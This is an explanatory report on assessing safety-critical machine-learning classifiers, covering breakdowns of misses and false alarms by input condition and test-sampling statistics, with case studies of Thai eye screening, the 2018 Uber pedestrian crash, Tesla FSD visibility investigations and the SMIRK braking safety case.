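The breakdown also helps the operator choose a remedy. Heated sensor covers that kept the winter mix the same as the normal one would prevent 236 failures per 10,000 demands. Retraining that raised the success rate with both primary attributes from 99.5% to 99.9% would prevent only 33.

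### Misses, false alarms and severity

The table counts a missed person and a false alarm as one failure each. In *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022) argue that in most safety-critical systems misses are the direct cause of accidents, while false alarms mainly make the system less available. Common measures don't reflect this difference. Accuracy treats both errors alike, and precision and the F-score put more emphasis on correct alarms than on misses.

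One proposed method derives a limit on misses from a hazard analysis of the whole system. For a classifier that detects intrusions on a car's internal data network, this gave an acceptable level of 0.01. False alarms can also cause harm. For example, a tram that brakes hard for a plastic bag can injure standing passengers.

Suppose one object in five is a person, and the tram's normal failures divide as follows. The last column weights a miss at 25 and a false alarm at 1.

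| Attributes available | People missed per 10,000 demands | False alarms per 10,000 demands | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both primary | 20 | 25 | 525 |
| One primary | 10 | 14 | 264 |
| Secondary only | 12 | 48 | 348 |

Secondary-only inputs caused the most failures, but inputs with both primary attributes caused the most harm if a miss counts at least about three times as much as a false alarm. In winter, secondary-only inputs caused the most harm, about 70% of the total.

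A developer would use total harm to decide where to improve the classifier. An operator deciding whether to run trams with iced-up sensors needs the harm per demand, which is about 30 times higher with only secondary attributes than with both primary ones.

Severity can also enter the training. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained models to predict a robot's failures about five seconds ahead, with a cost of 1 for straying from the route, 5 for a near miss and 25 for a collision. The main simulation produced no collisions, so the serious failures in these results are all near misses:

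| Model | Near misses predicted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, severity ignored | 85.1% | 14% |
| The same, training examples weighted by cost | 98.5% | 33% |
| The same, costs also adjusted to the robot's situation | 99.8% | 50% |

Most of this gain came from raising more alarms. When Ferzana compared methods at equal false-alarm rates, the advantage shrank to 0.2 percentage points (98.6% against 98.4%). The buyer of a safety function gains more from a better model than from weighting a weak one by severity. XGBoost, a stronger type of model, predicted 99.8% of near misses without any such weighting, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

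The adjusted version multiplies each cost by $1 + 0.5V + U + 1.5P$, where $V$ is the robot's speed, $U$ the uncertainty of its sensors and $P$ its closeness to an obstacle, each between 0 and 1. When all three are 1, a near miss has a cost of 20, almost as high as that of an ordinary collision. Speed plausibly makes a failure more harmful, but poor sensing mainly makes it more likely, so a developer who already reports failure rates by sensor condition would count the effect of poor sensing twice.

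Ferzana also reports a "cost detection rate", the share of the total cost of failures that the model predicts. This metric suits safety better than accuracy does, but it doesn't count false alarms, so a model that always raises the alarm scores 100%.

When one class is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false, as with the monitors for unfamiliar inputs. Salako and Muhammad note that AUROC can be misleading in such cases. A breakdown should therefore give the counts of misses and false alarms for each group, and apply any severity weights afterwards, where readers can change them.

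### Which attributes come first?

The tram's engineers could rank its attributes in at least four ways:

| Method | When it is possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking | Before any data exist | The model may rely on other attributes than people do |
| Frequency in use | Once field data exist | A common attribute can be useless |
| The model's own feature importance | After training | It shows what the model uses, which may change with retraining |
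| Success with the attribute minus success without it | After testing | It can overlook attributes that back each other up |

Feature importance is a poor guide to which attributes matter when others are missing. In the earlier radar example, a model trained on complete tracks could ignore altitude, even though altitude was the only useful attribute left when speed was missing.

The last method comes from reliability engineering, where engineers compare how often a system works with a component and without it. For attribute $i$ of a classifier, the importance is

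$$I_i = P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ absent})$$

This measures what a buyer cares about, but the result depends on the state of the other attributes. Suppose testers start with complete inputs and blank one attribute at a time:

| Attribute removed | Success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | |
| Lidar outline | 97% | 2.5 points |
| Heat pattern | 97% | 2.5 points |
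| Radar speed | 96% | 3.5 points |
| Lidar outline and heat pattern | 70% | 29.5 points |

When attributes are removed one at a time, the lidar outline and the heat pattern both look less important than the radar speed, because each can substitute for the other. An engineer who relied on those tests alone might label both as secondary and spend less on maintaining them, which would make the 29.5-point loss that occurs when both are missing more likely.

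Removing attributes in pairs exposes the problem. Another remedy is to average over the conditions that occur in use. Suppose that in the tram's normal operation the lidar alone is missing on 4% of demands, the thermal camera alone on 4%, and both on 2%. The success rate is then 99.4% when the lidar works and 88.0% when it doesn't, so the lidar's importance is 11.4 percentage points.

If the two sensors failed independently, each on 6% of demands, the figure would be only 4.0 points. The rest comes from their tendency to fail together, which one-at-a-time tests can't detect. However, when the figures come from operating records, part of the difference may be due to conditions such as heavy snow, which can block the lidar and also hide the person from every other sensor. Blanking the lidar in recorded inputs separates the two effects.

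Zaitseva, Levashenko and Stankevich (2023), in *Importance analysis in the evaluation of input attributes of classifiers*, apply a related measure to a learned model. They convert the trained classifier into a table that lists its output for each combination of attribute values, then analyse the table as an engineer would analyse which component failures bring a system down. In the simplest case, an attribute's "structural importance" is the share of combinations of the other attributes' values for which changing that attribute changes the output.

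The paper's example is a decision tree about when to perform a tracheostomy on patients with COVID-19. Removing the attributes with zero importance did not change the tree's performance, but the two-page paper gives no accuracy figures. The method measures how much each attribute influences the answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Zaitseva and colleagues suggest that developers could also omit attributes with small importance, which is risky for a safety function. Suppose a classifier reports a person if any of six sensors indicates one. Changing one sensor's reading changes the output only when the other five all indicate nobody, which is 1 of 32 combinations. Each sensor therefore has an importance of only about 3%, and a developer who deleted every attribute below 5% would delete all six.

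### Combinations of conditions

Inputs can be grouped by weather, light and distance, which also affect a classifier, as well as by available attributes. The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), sets out how to choose among them.

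Developers first list the conditions that could affect quality, with the values each can take. For a classifier that reads traffic lights, the guideline's example has three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather, or 36 combinations. Developers then remove the impossible ones. In Tokyo, they would remove snow in summer but keep snow in spring, which is rare but which the classifier still has to handle. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a combination with no data was impossible or had been missed in testing.

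If 10 to 20 combinations remain, AIST advises checking that each one appears in both the training and the test data. Larger numbers require a compromise. Another of its examples, a model that predicts a shop's sales, has five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and a local event or none. The guideline gives the total as 700, but including the events makes it $5 \times 5 \times 7 \times 4 \times 2 = 1{,}400$.

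Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software, reduces this number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The shop has 205 pairs, such as "Monday and snow" or "evening and winter". Since each full combination contains ten pairs, a well-chosen set of 35 combinations includes all 205. If each case needed 300 examples, the total would fall from 420,000 to 10,500.

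AIST expects pairwise coverage for particularly important risk factors at the second of its three levels of rigour. At the third, developers choose between pairs, triples and other criteria according to the severity of the risk. The 2023 edition does not specify what more the higher safety levels would require. AIST published a fourth edition in Japanese in December 2023, and the *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has an appendix on it.

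Pair-wise coverage needs only one test for each pair of conditions, which is a greater weakness for classifiers than for ordinary software. A program usually gives the same result under the same conditions, so one test can expose a fault. A classifier may label 70% of snowy-evening images correctly, and one such image is not nearly enough to estimate that rate. Pair-wise tests also miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a person in dark clothing, at night, in fog.

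*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) adapts the AIST method to refineries and chemical plants. In one of its examples, a classifier uses photographs of pipes, perhaps taken by a drone, to select which pipes an engineer should inspect.

An engineer reviews every image that the classifier flags but none of the others, so corrosion that the classifier misses gets no second check. The guidelines therefore set separate requirements for misses and false alarms. Under them, developers should combine serious risk factors with sunlight, weather, season and time of day. According to the guidelines, paint can also change a pipe's colour and snow can hide its surface, which removes the primary attribute even when the camera works perfectly.

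*Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting pedestrian detection results by distance. It gives braking distances of 10 metres at 30 km/h and 29 metres at 50 km/h, and suggests evaluating detection at 10–20 and 30–50 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that first detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead can't stop in time, so good results in the nearer band don't make up for poor ones in the farther band. The paper also gives priority to pedestrians in the vehicle's path. It reports no measured rates for the bands.

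An important group may also be one that nobody listed. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, and 80 of the 100 positive test images show patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. If the model detects 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20, it detects 84% overall but only 40% of the untreated cases, where detection matters most. A breakdown by age, sex and hospital could miss this gap completely. Someone has to look through the errors for a common feature, then test the model on new images from the suspected group.

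### Pedestrians in fog

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, break down real measurements by attribute priority. They trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They counted how many of the people in 10,000 validation images the detector found.

Small groups need a range as well as a percentage. The ranges below use Wilson's interval, which *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) recommends for success rates near 0 or 1. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ tests, it runs between

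$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \left(\frac{z}{2n}\right)^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. After 20 correct answers in 20 tests, the simplest textbook formula gives 100% with no uncertainty at all, whereas Wilson's gives 84–100%.

| Situation | People found / present | Share found | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 / 24,650 | 65.3% | 64.7–65.9% |
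| Clear, daytime | 2,758 / 4,242 | 65.0% | 63.6–66.4% |
| Rainy, night | 218 / 375 | 58.1% | 53.1–63.0% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 / 22 | 22.7% | 10.1–43.4% |

The overall figure of 65% is close to the figure for clear days but far above the one for fog. Herd and colleagues mainly conclude that the foggy group needs more tests. But even the top of that group's range is far below the figure for clear days, so the data already point to a real weakness. If fog at dawn or dusk made no difference, a result this poor would occur by chance about once in 18,000 tries.

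That calculation treats the 22 people as independent tests, although several may have been in the same image. A breakdown should therefore give the number of separate scenes as well as the number of people.

Fog also accounts for very few of the detector's errors. Of the 8,549 people it missed, 17 were in fog at dawn or dusk and 1,484 were out on clear days. A developer who wants to reduce total misses should start with clear days, perhaps by analysing near pedestrians separately from distant or half-hidden ones, which the study does not do. An operator on a foggy coast should give fog a higher priority.

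CUBICS is a method for keeping such figures up to date. It stores a separate estimate for each situation and combines them according to how often each situation occurs. If the system gives rain a probability of 80%, a new failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Each estimate starts from the prior described earlier, in which all rates are equally likely, so the figure for the foggy group becomes $(5+1)/(22+2) = 25\%$.

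The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS turns the raw detection rate of 0% into an estimate of 33%, with a warning of high uncertainty. With so little data, the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, so the warning is more useful than the estimate.

Mislabelled conditions are a bigger danger. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other groups and found that small groups quickly looked better than they were. They conclude that this mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence, but their own counts suggest that it can. If 1% of the people on clear days were labelled "foggy, dawn or dusk", the foggy group would grow to about 64 people, of whom the detector found 32. The group's detection rate would rise from 23% to 50%, with a range of 38–62% that excludes the original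 figure. Someone should check the labels of every small group by hand, which is feasible because the groups are small.

### Too many groups and too few tests

Fine breakdowns can leave too little data in each group. A random sample of 1,000 tram demands, for example, would include only about 20 with secondary attributes alone. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic set of driving conditions would produce many nearly empty groups.

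Testers can avoid much of this problem by giving rare groups extra tests and then correcting the weights, as in the level-crossing example. For a fixed number of tests, the overall success rate is most precise when the number in group $g$ is proportional to

$$w_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of demands and $p_g$ its expected success rate. For 10,000 tests of the tram, the rule gives roughly these numbers:

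| | Random sample | Planned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with both primary attributes | 9,000 | 7,400 |
| Tests with one primary attribute | 800 | 1,600 |
| Tests with secondary attributes only | 200 | 1,000 |
| 95% range for secondary only | 63–76% | 67–73% |
| Margin on the overall success rate | ±0.22 points | ±0.17 points |

The planned sample has five times as many tests in the weakest group and also gives a more precise total. Extra tests for missing attributes can take little work, because the tester can blank the lidar and thermal data in existing recordings. Extra tests in real fog require collecting new images.

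Rare conditions can make a purely random sample impossible. In AIST's example, an event occurs once in a million inputs and the developer needs 100 training examples of it, so a data set with natural proportions would need 100 million examples. When a developer can't find enough data for a combination, the guideline allows looser coverage, but the developer must record which cases to check in tests of the whole system. A buyer should ask for that record, since it lists the conditions for which the classifier has no reliable success rate.

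Testing many groups also makes a misleading result more likely. If 20 groups all meet their requirements and each has a 5% chance of failing its test by bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. Passing a bad group is the more dangerous mistake. If 20 bad groups each have a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average. Reducing that chance to 0.25% per group keeps the risk of passing any of them below 5%. When no failures are allowed, this only doubles the number of tests per group, because $\ln 0.0025$ is twice $\ln 0.05$.

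This correction doesn't cover groups that someone picks after seeing the results. A developer who searches hundreds of combinations will find some that look terrible or excellent by chance. Such a search can suggest groups, but the developer should then measure them on fresh data.

Small groups can also be merged if the classifier fails on them for similar reasons, as it might in heavy snow and thick fog. Statisticians also use partial pooling, which pulls each small group's estimate towards the overall average. This usually makes the estimates more accurate on the whole, but it can hide a poor result in one group, which is what a safety reviewer is looking for. For example, adding 20 notional tests at the overall rate of 65% to the foggy group would raise its estimate from 23% to 43%. The report should therefore print the raw counts next to any pooled estimate.

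Some groups will still have almost no tests. As with untested cells, a cautious buyer can assume that the classifier always fails on them. If nobody had tested the tram with secondary attributes only, its assumed overall success rate would be 97.3% in normal operation, which might be acceptable. In winter the rate would be 89.4%, and the operator would have to pay for the missing tests or stop the trams when both sensors ice up.

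## What has happened in deployed systems

Records of deployed systems can include conditions that testers did not anticipate and show what people do when a classifier withholds an answer or gives a wrong one. Field researchers and accident investigators have documented a few cases in enough detail to distinguish the classifier's errors from those of the surrounding system and the people involved.

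### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so Google equipped 11 clinics with a classifier that screens photographs of the eye for the disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the classifier and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

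Beede and colleagues describe how nurses previously emailed the photographs to an eye doctor elsewhere, who usually replied within one to two weeks. The classifier could give a result in less than ten minutes. It had also done well when Raumviboonsuk and colleagues (2018) compared it with human graders in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but included only "gradable" ones, meaning those clear enough to assess.

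In clinics using Google's medical AI, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). If a classifier rejects 20% of images and is right on 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 72% of all images.

A monitor should withhold an answer on a dark photograph, but the fallback caused problems. Staff told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. For these patients the new system could be worse than the old one, in which a remote doctor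 reviewed the photograph and the patient travelled only if the doctor saw a reason for an examination. Sending rejected photographs to the remote doctor, as before, might have spared some of them the journey.

The fallback would also have been hard to run nationally. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen about 2.7 million people a year, 60% of those with diabetes. If one in five needed an appointment because of a poor photograph, each of the 200 retinal specialists would have 2,700 extra appointments a year.

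The rejection rate doesn't show how many patients were affected. With one photograph per eye, rejecting 20% of images would affect 20% of patients if both photographs always failed together, or 36% if they failed independently. The rate also doesn't show how many rejected photographs contained signs of disease, or how many patients made the second trip. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the quality threshold prevented more harm than it caused.

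*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later study in Thailand's screening programme, found that the classifier detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images. Both correctly classified 95% of patients without such disease. The study enrolled only patients whose eyes could be photographed, so it can't show what happens to patients whose eyes can't be.

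### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar, eight radars and several cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures. The input was intact but unusual, since it showed a person walking beside a bicycle away from any crossing.

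The software used an object's class to predict where it would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object, labelled "other", would stay still. It also used the object's previous positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
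| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but each time her label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no past movement. The classifier never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough to predict her path, because the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It could predict such a path only from their observed movement, and only while the label stayed the same.

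The classifier produced the wrong labels, but the system discarded the positions because it was designed to. An object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a hazard whatever its class, and a system that kept the positions could have recognised it as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second without warning the human operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

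A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that the failure to predict the woman's path mattered more than the one-second delay in braking. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, and within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have been early enough for the car to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was only about 22 metres away, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The delay probably made the collision worse, but by then the collision was already almost unavoidable for the software.

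Two possible safeguards were not working. The first was the operator, who looked down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

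The second was the car's own Volvo emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

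Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software. By Uber's account, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is evidence that the engineers fixed this failure, but because they knew the case in advance, it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

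Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing the road outside crosswalks, but the exact frequency is unknown. If it happened once in 1,000 trips, there would have been about 50 such encounters. Even if the software had handled all 50 correctly without the operator's help, this would only support a claim that it fails in fewer than about 6% of such encounters.

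### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla added a runtime monitor, called the degradation detection system, that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in reduced visibility on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. By the time it published its first-phase findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses,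 NHTSA also found further crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The classifier and its monitor therefore seem to have failed together, as can happen when both depend on the same cameras.

The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

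NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported in March that the agency was examining six more incidents that might be related. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation in October without reporting an outcome.

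The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raises a different supervision problem from the one in Tempe. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they needed to act. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks about public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Even an attentive driver cannot be relied on to take over if they believe this and hear no warning.

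Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these nine crashes, because the number of miles FSD drove in poor visibility is unknown. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla publishes the average distance driven between major collisions, which it defines as those in which an airbag deploys. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives a recent figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD on. Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking had a major collision about every 2.1 million miles. This is some evidence that FSD and a driver together do well on average, although people may choose to use FSD on easier roads. The figures don't measure how often the software alone succeeds, because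 a crash usually requires the driver to fail as well. They also combine fog with clear weather.

Even complete answers to NHTSA's letter may not show how often drivers meet the conditions in which the monitor fails. The agency asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how often the monitor was right and wrong in Tesla's evaluations. Those figures would help to assess how the monitor performs in tests.

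### What incident records leave out

A well-recorded accident can show that a dangerous combination exists that nobody thought to test. The Tempe crash combined an unusual pedestrian, changing labels, suppressed braking and a distracted operator. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the suppressed braking and the distracted operator, and a test of emergency braking with a correctly labelled pedestrian would have missed the changing labels.

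The evidence is much weaker when important fields are missing. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reported on crash records that Tesla had submitted to NHTSA. According to the summary in OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), in two crashes in October 2025, Teslas stopped on motorways and other vehicles then hit them from behind. The records show a speed of 0 mph and driver assistance "verified engaged". Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was in the approved operating area.

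The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception error. Or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill. If the software then stopped because they did not respond, the fallback worked as designed but left the car in a dangerous place. These two problems need different repairs, and the public records don't show which one occurred.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in California drove through cones, flares and emergency lights at a closed section of motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers, according to Digital Trends. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. A closed motorway is the kind of unfamiliar scene that could confuse a classifier, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash isn't yet evidence of how FSD handles such scenes.

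A single recorded signal can settle whether a recognition failure caused a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Without the pedal data, the crash might have been attributed to the system failing to recognise the house.

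Errors that cause no harm are rarely recorded. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car struck something in only two. These records gave little warning of a problem with pedestrians, because they would not include cases where a car misclassified a person but didn't hit them. Arizona's authorities could not have seen the problem either. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that they had collected no information from companies to monitor the safety of automated cars.

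Bystanders sometimes record errors that cause no harm. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Three videos may establish that this happens, but they can't show how often.

Investigators must also work out what conditions the classifier faced, and the obvious evidence can be misleading. In the dashcam video from Tempe, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the road seem very dark. NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night found that people could see considerably better there than the video suggested. An analyst who relied on the video alone might have used the classifier's success rate for the wrong lighting conditions.

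### What would have to be logged

To calculate a success rate for each input condition, an operator needs records of ordinary decisions as well as accidents:

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| The number of demands in each input condition | Without it, failures have no denominator |
| Which inputs were present, missing, sparse or damaged, with a physical measure such as visibility in metres | To put each demand in the right group |
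| Each label and its score, including every change | To find unstable classifications |
| Whether and when the monitor rejected the input or warned someone | To separate wrong answers from rejections and late warnings |
| What the fallback did and how the case ended | To measure the cost of rejection |
| The correct answer for a random sample | To estimate errors that caused no harm |
| The software version and which functions were active | To avoid mixing different systems |

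A demand should be an event, such as one pedestrian crossing the road, rather than a single video frame. The count of demands can't come only from the classifier's own detections, because a vehicle it never detected would not be in the log. Reviewers could watch random stretches of video, or the operator could fit some cars with an extra lidar and compare the two sets of detections.

The input condition also needs to be recorded from an independent source. If a car logs fog only when its monitor detects it, the log records any fog the monitor misses as clear weather. Results in fog then look better than they are, and the monitor appears never to miss fog. Weather stations, a different type of sensor or human reviewers can provide a check.

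Nobody has to label every input. Suppose that a classifier meets $N$ demands in one condition and answers $A$ of them, and that reviewers check a random sample of $n$ answers and find $k$ correct. The estimated success rate is

$$\frac{A}{N} \times \frac{k}{n}$$

For example, a fleet might log 20,000 demands in fog, of which the classifier answers 15,000 and the monitor rejects 5,000. If 450 of 500 sampled answers are right, the success rate is 75% × 90% = 67.5%, and about 1,500 answers were wrong. If reviewers also sample 200 rejections and find that 120 of the withheld labels were wrong, the monitor prevented about 3,000 errors and withheld about 2,000 correct answers. Of the 1,500 wrong answers, an accident database would contain only those that ended in a crash.

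Random samples are less useful when errors are rare. If the classifier is wrong once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 will probably contain no errors. Operators can also save suspicious events, such as sudden takeovers by the driver, disagreements between sensors, or objects whose labels change several times. Checking for label changes could have flagged any cases like the one in Tempe on earlier trips. Including these events in the success rate would bias it unless analysts weight them to account for how they were selected.

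This would be much easier in an eye clinic than on a road, because each patient's visit is a clear demand on the system and the software already records which photographs it rejected. The clinic would need to record the lighting and camera used, have a specialist grade a random sample of both accepted and rejected photographs, and check whether the patients it sent elsewhere were ever examined.

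## Safety cases and the standards that ask for them

Theory, tests and field records each provide part of the evidence about a classifier, and someone has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies using it. Engineers often set out that reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

For a classifier, the safety argument starts from a hazard, such as a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. The developer turns the hazard into a requirement, such as a limit on the share of pedestrians the classifier may miss, and runs tests to show that the classifier meets it. A monitor and a fallback deal with inputs that the tests don't cover. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold; for example, a classifier may pass every test of a requirement that is too lax to prevent the accident.

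Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a widely used method for building such arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fit their evidence into a template argument. They must always set requirements for both performance and robustness, and relate them to harm instead of general accuracy. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

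### The SMIRK emergency-braking system

Few companies publish their safety cases, but a Swedish research project published one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS, and the project released the software, data and complete argument.

SMIRK's radar looks for objects ahead. If the car would hit one in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian above the ground. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

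The operating limits are narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, clean sensors and at most one pedestrian. Fog, darkness and dirty lenses are outside these limits, so the safety case does not cover images degraded by them. The performance requirements apply only after the radar has reported an object. They set no limit on how many pedestrians the radar may miss, so the safety case for the whole car would have to cover those misses.

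A hazard workshop identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something harmless ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal and the driver can do nothing about it. Borg and colleagues turned these hazards into numerical limits. Here are the main ones, with the results on the data reserved for final verification:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
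|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The rates in the first two rows are calculated over all images, including the few without a pedestrian. When only images with a pedestrian are counted, the monitored system found 98% of pedestrians within 80 metres. SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second, and it did both easily.

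The test in the last row is looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-image runs have no more than one miss, but the test allowed 3% of runs to have more. The monitored system had more than one miss in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test without meeting the requirement.

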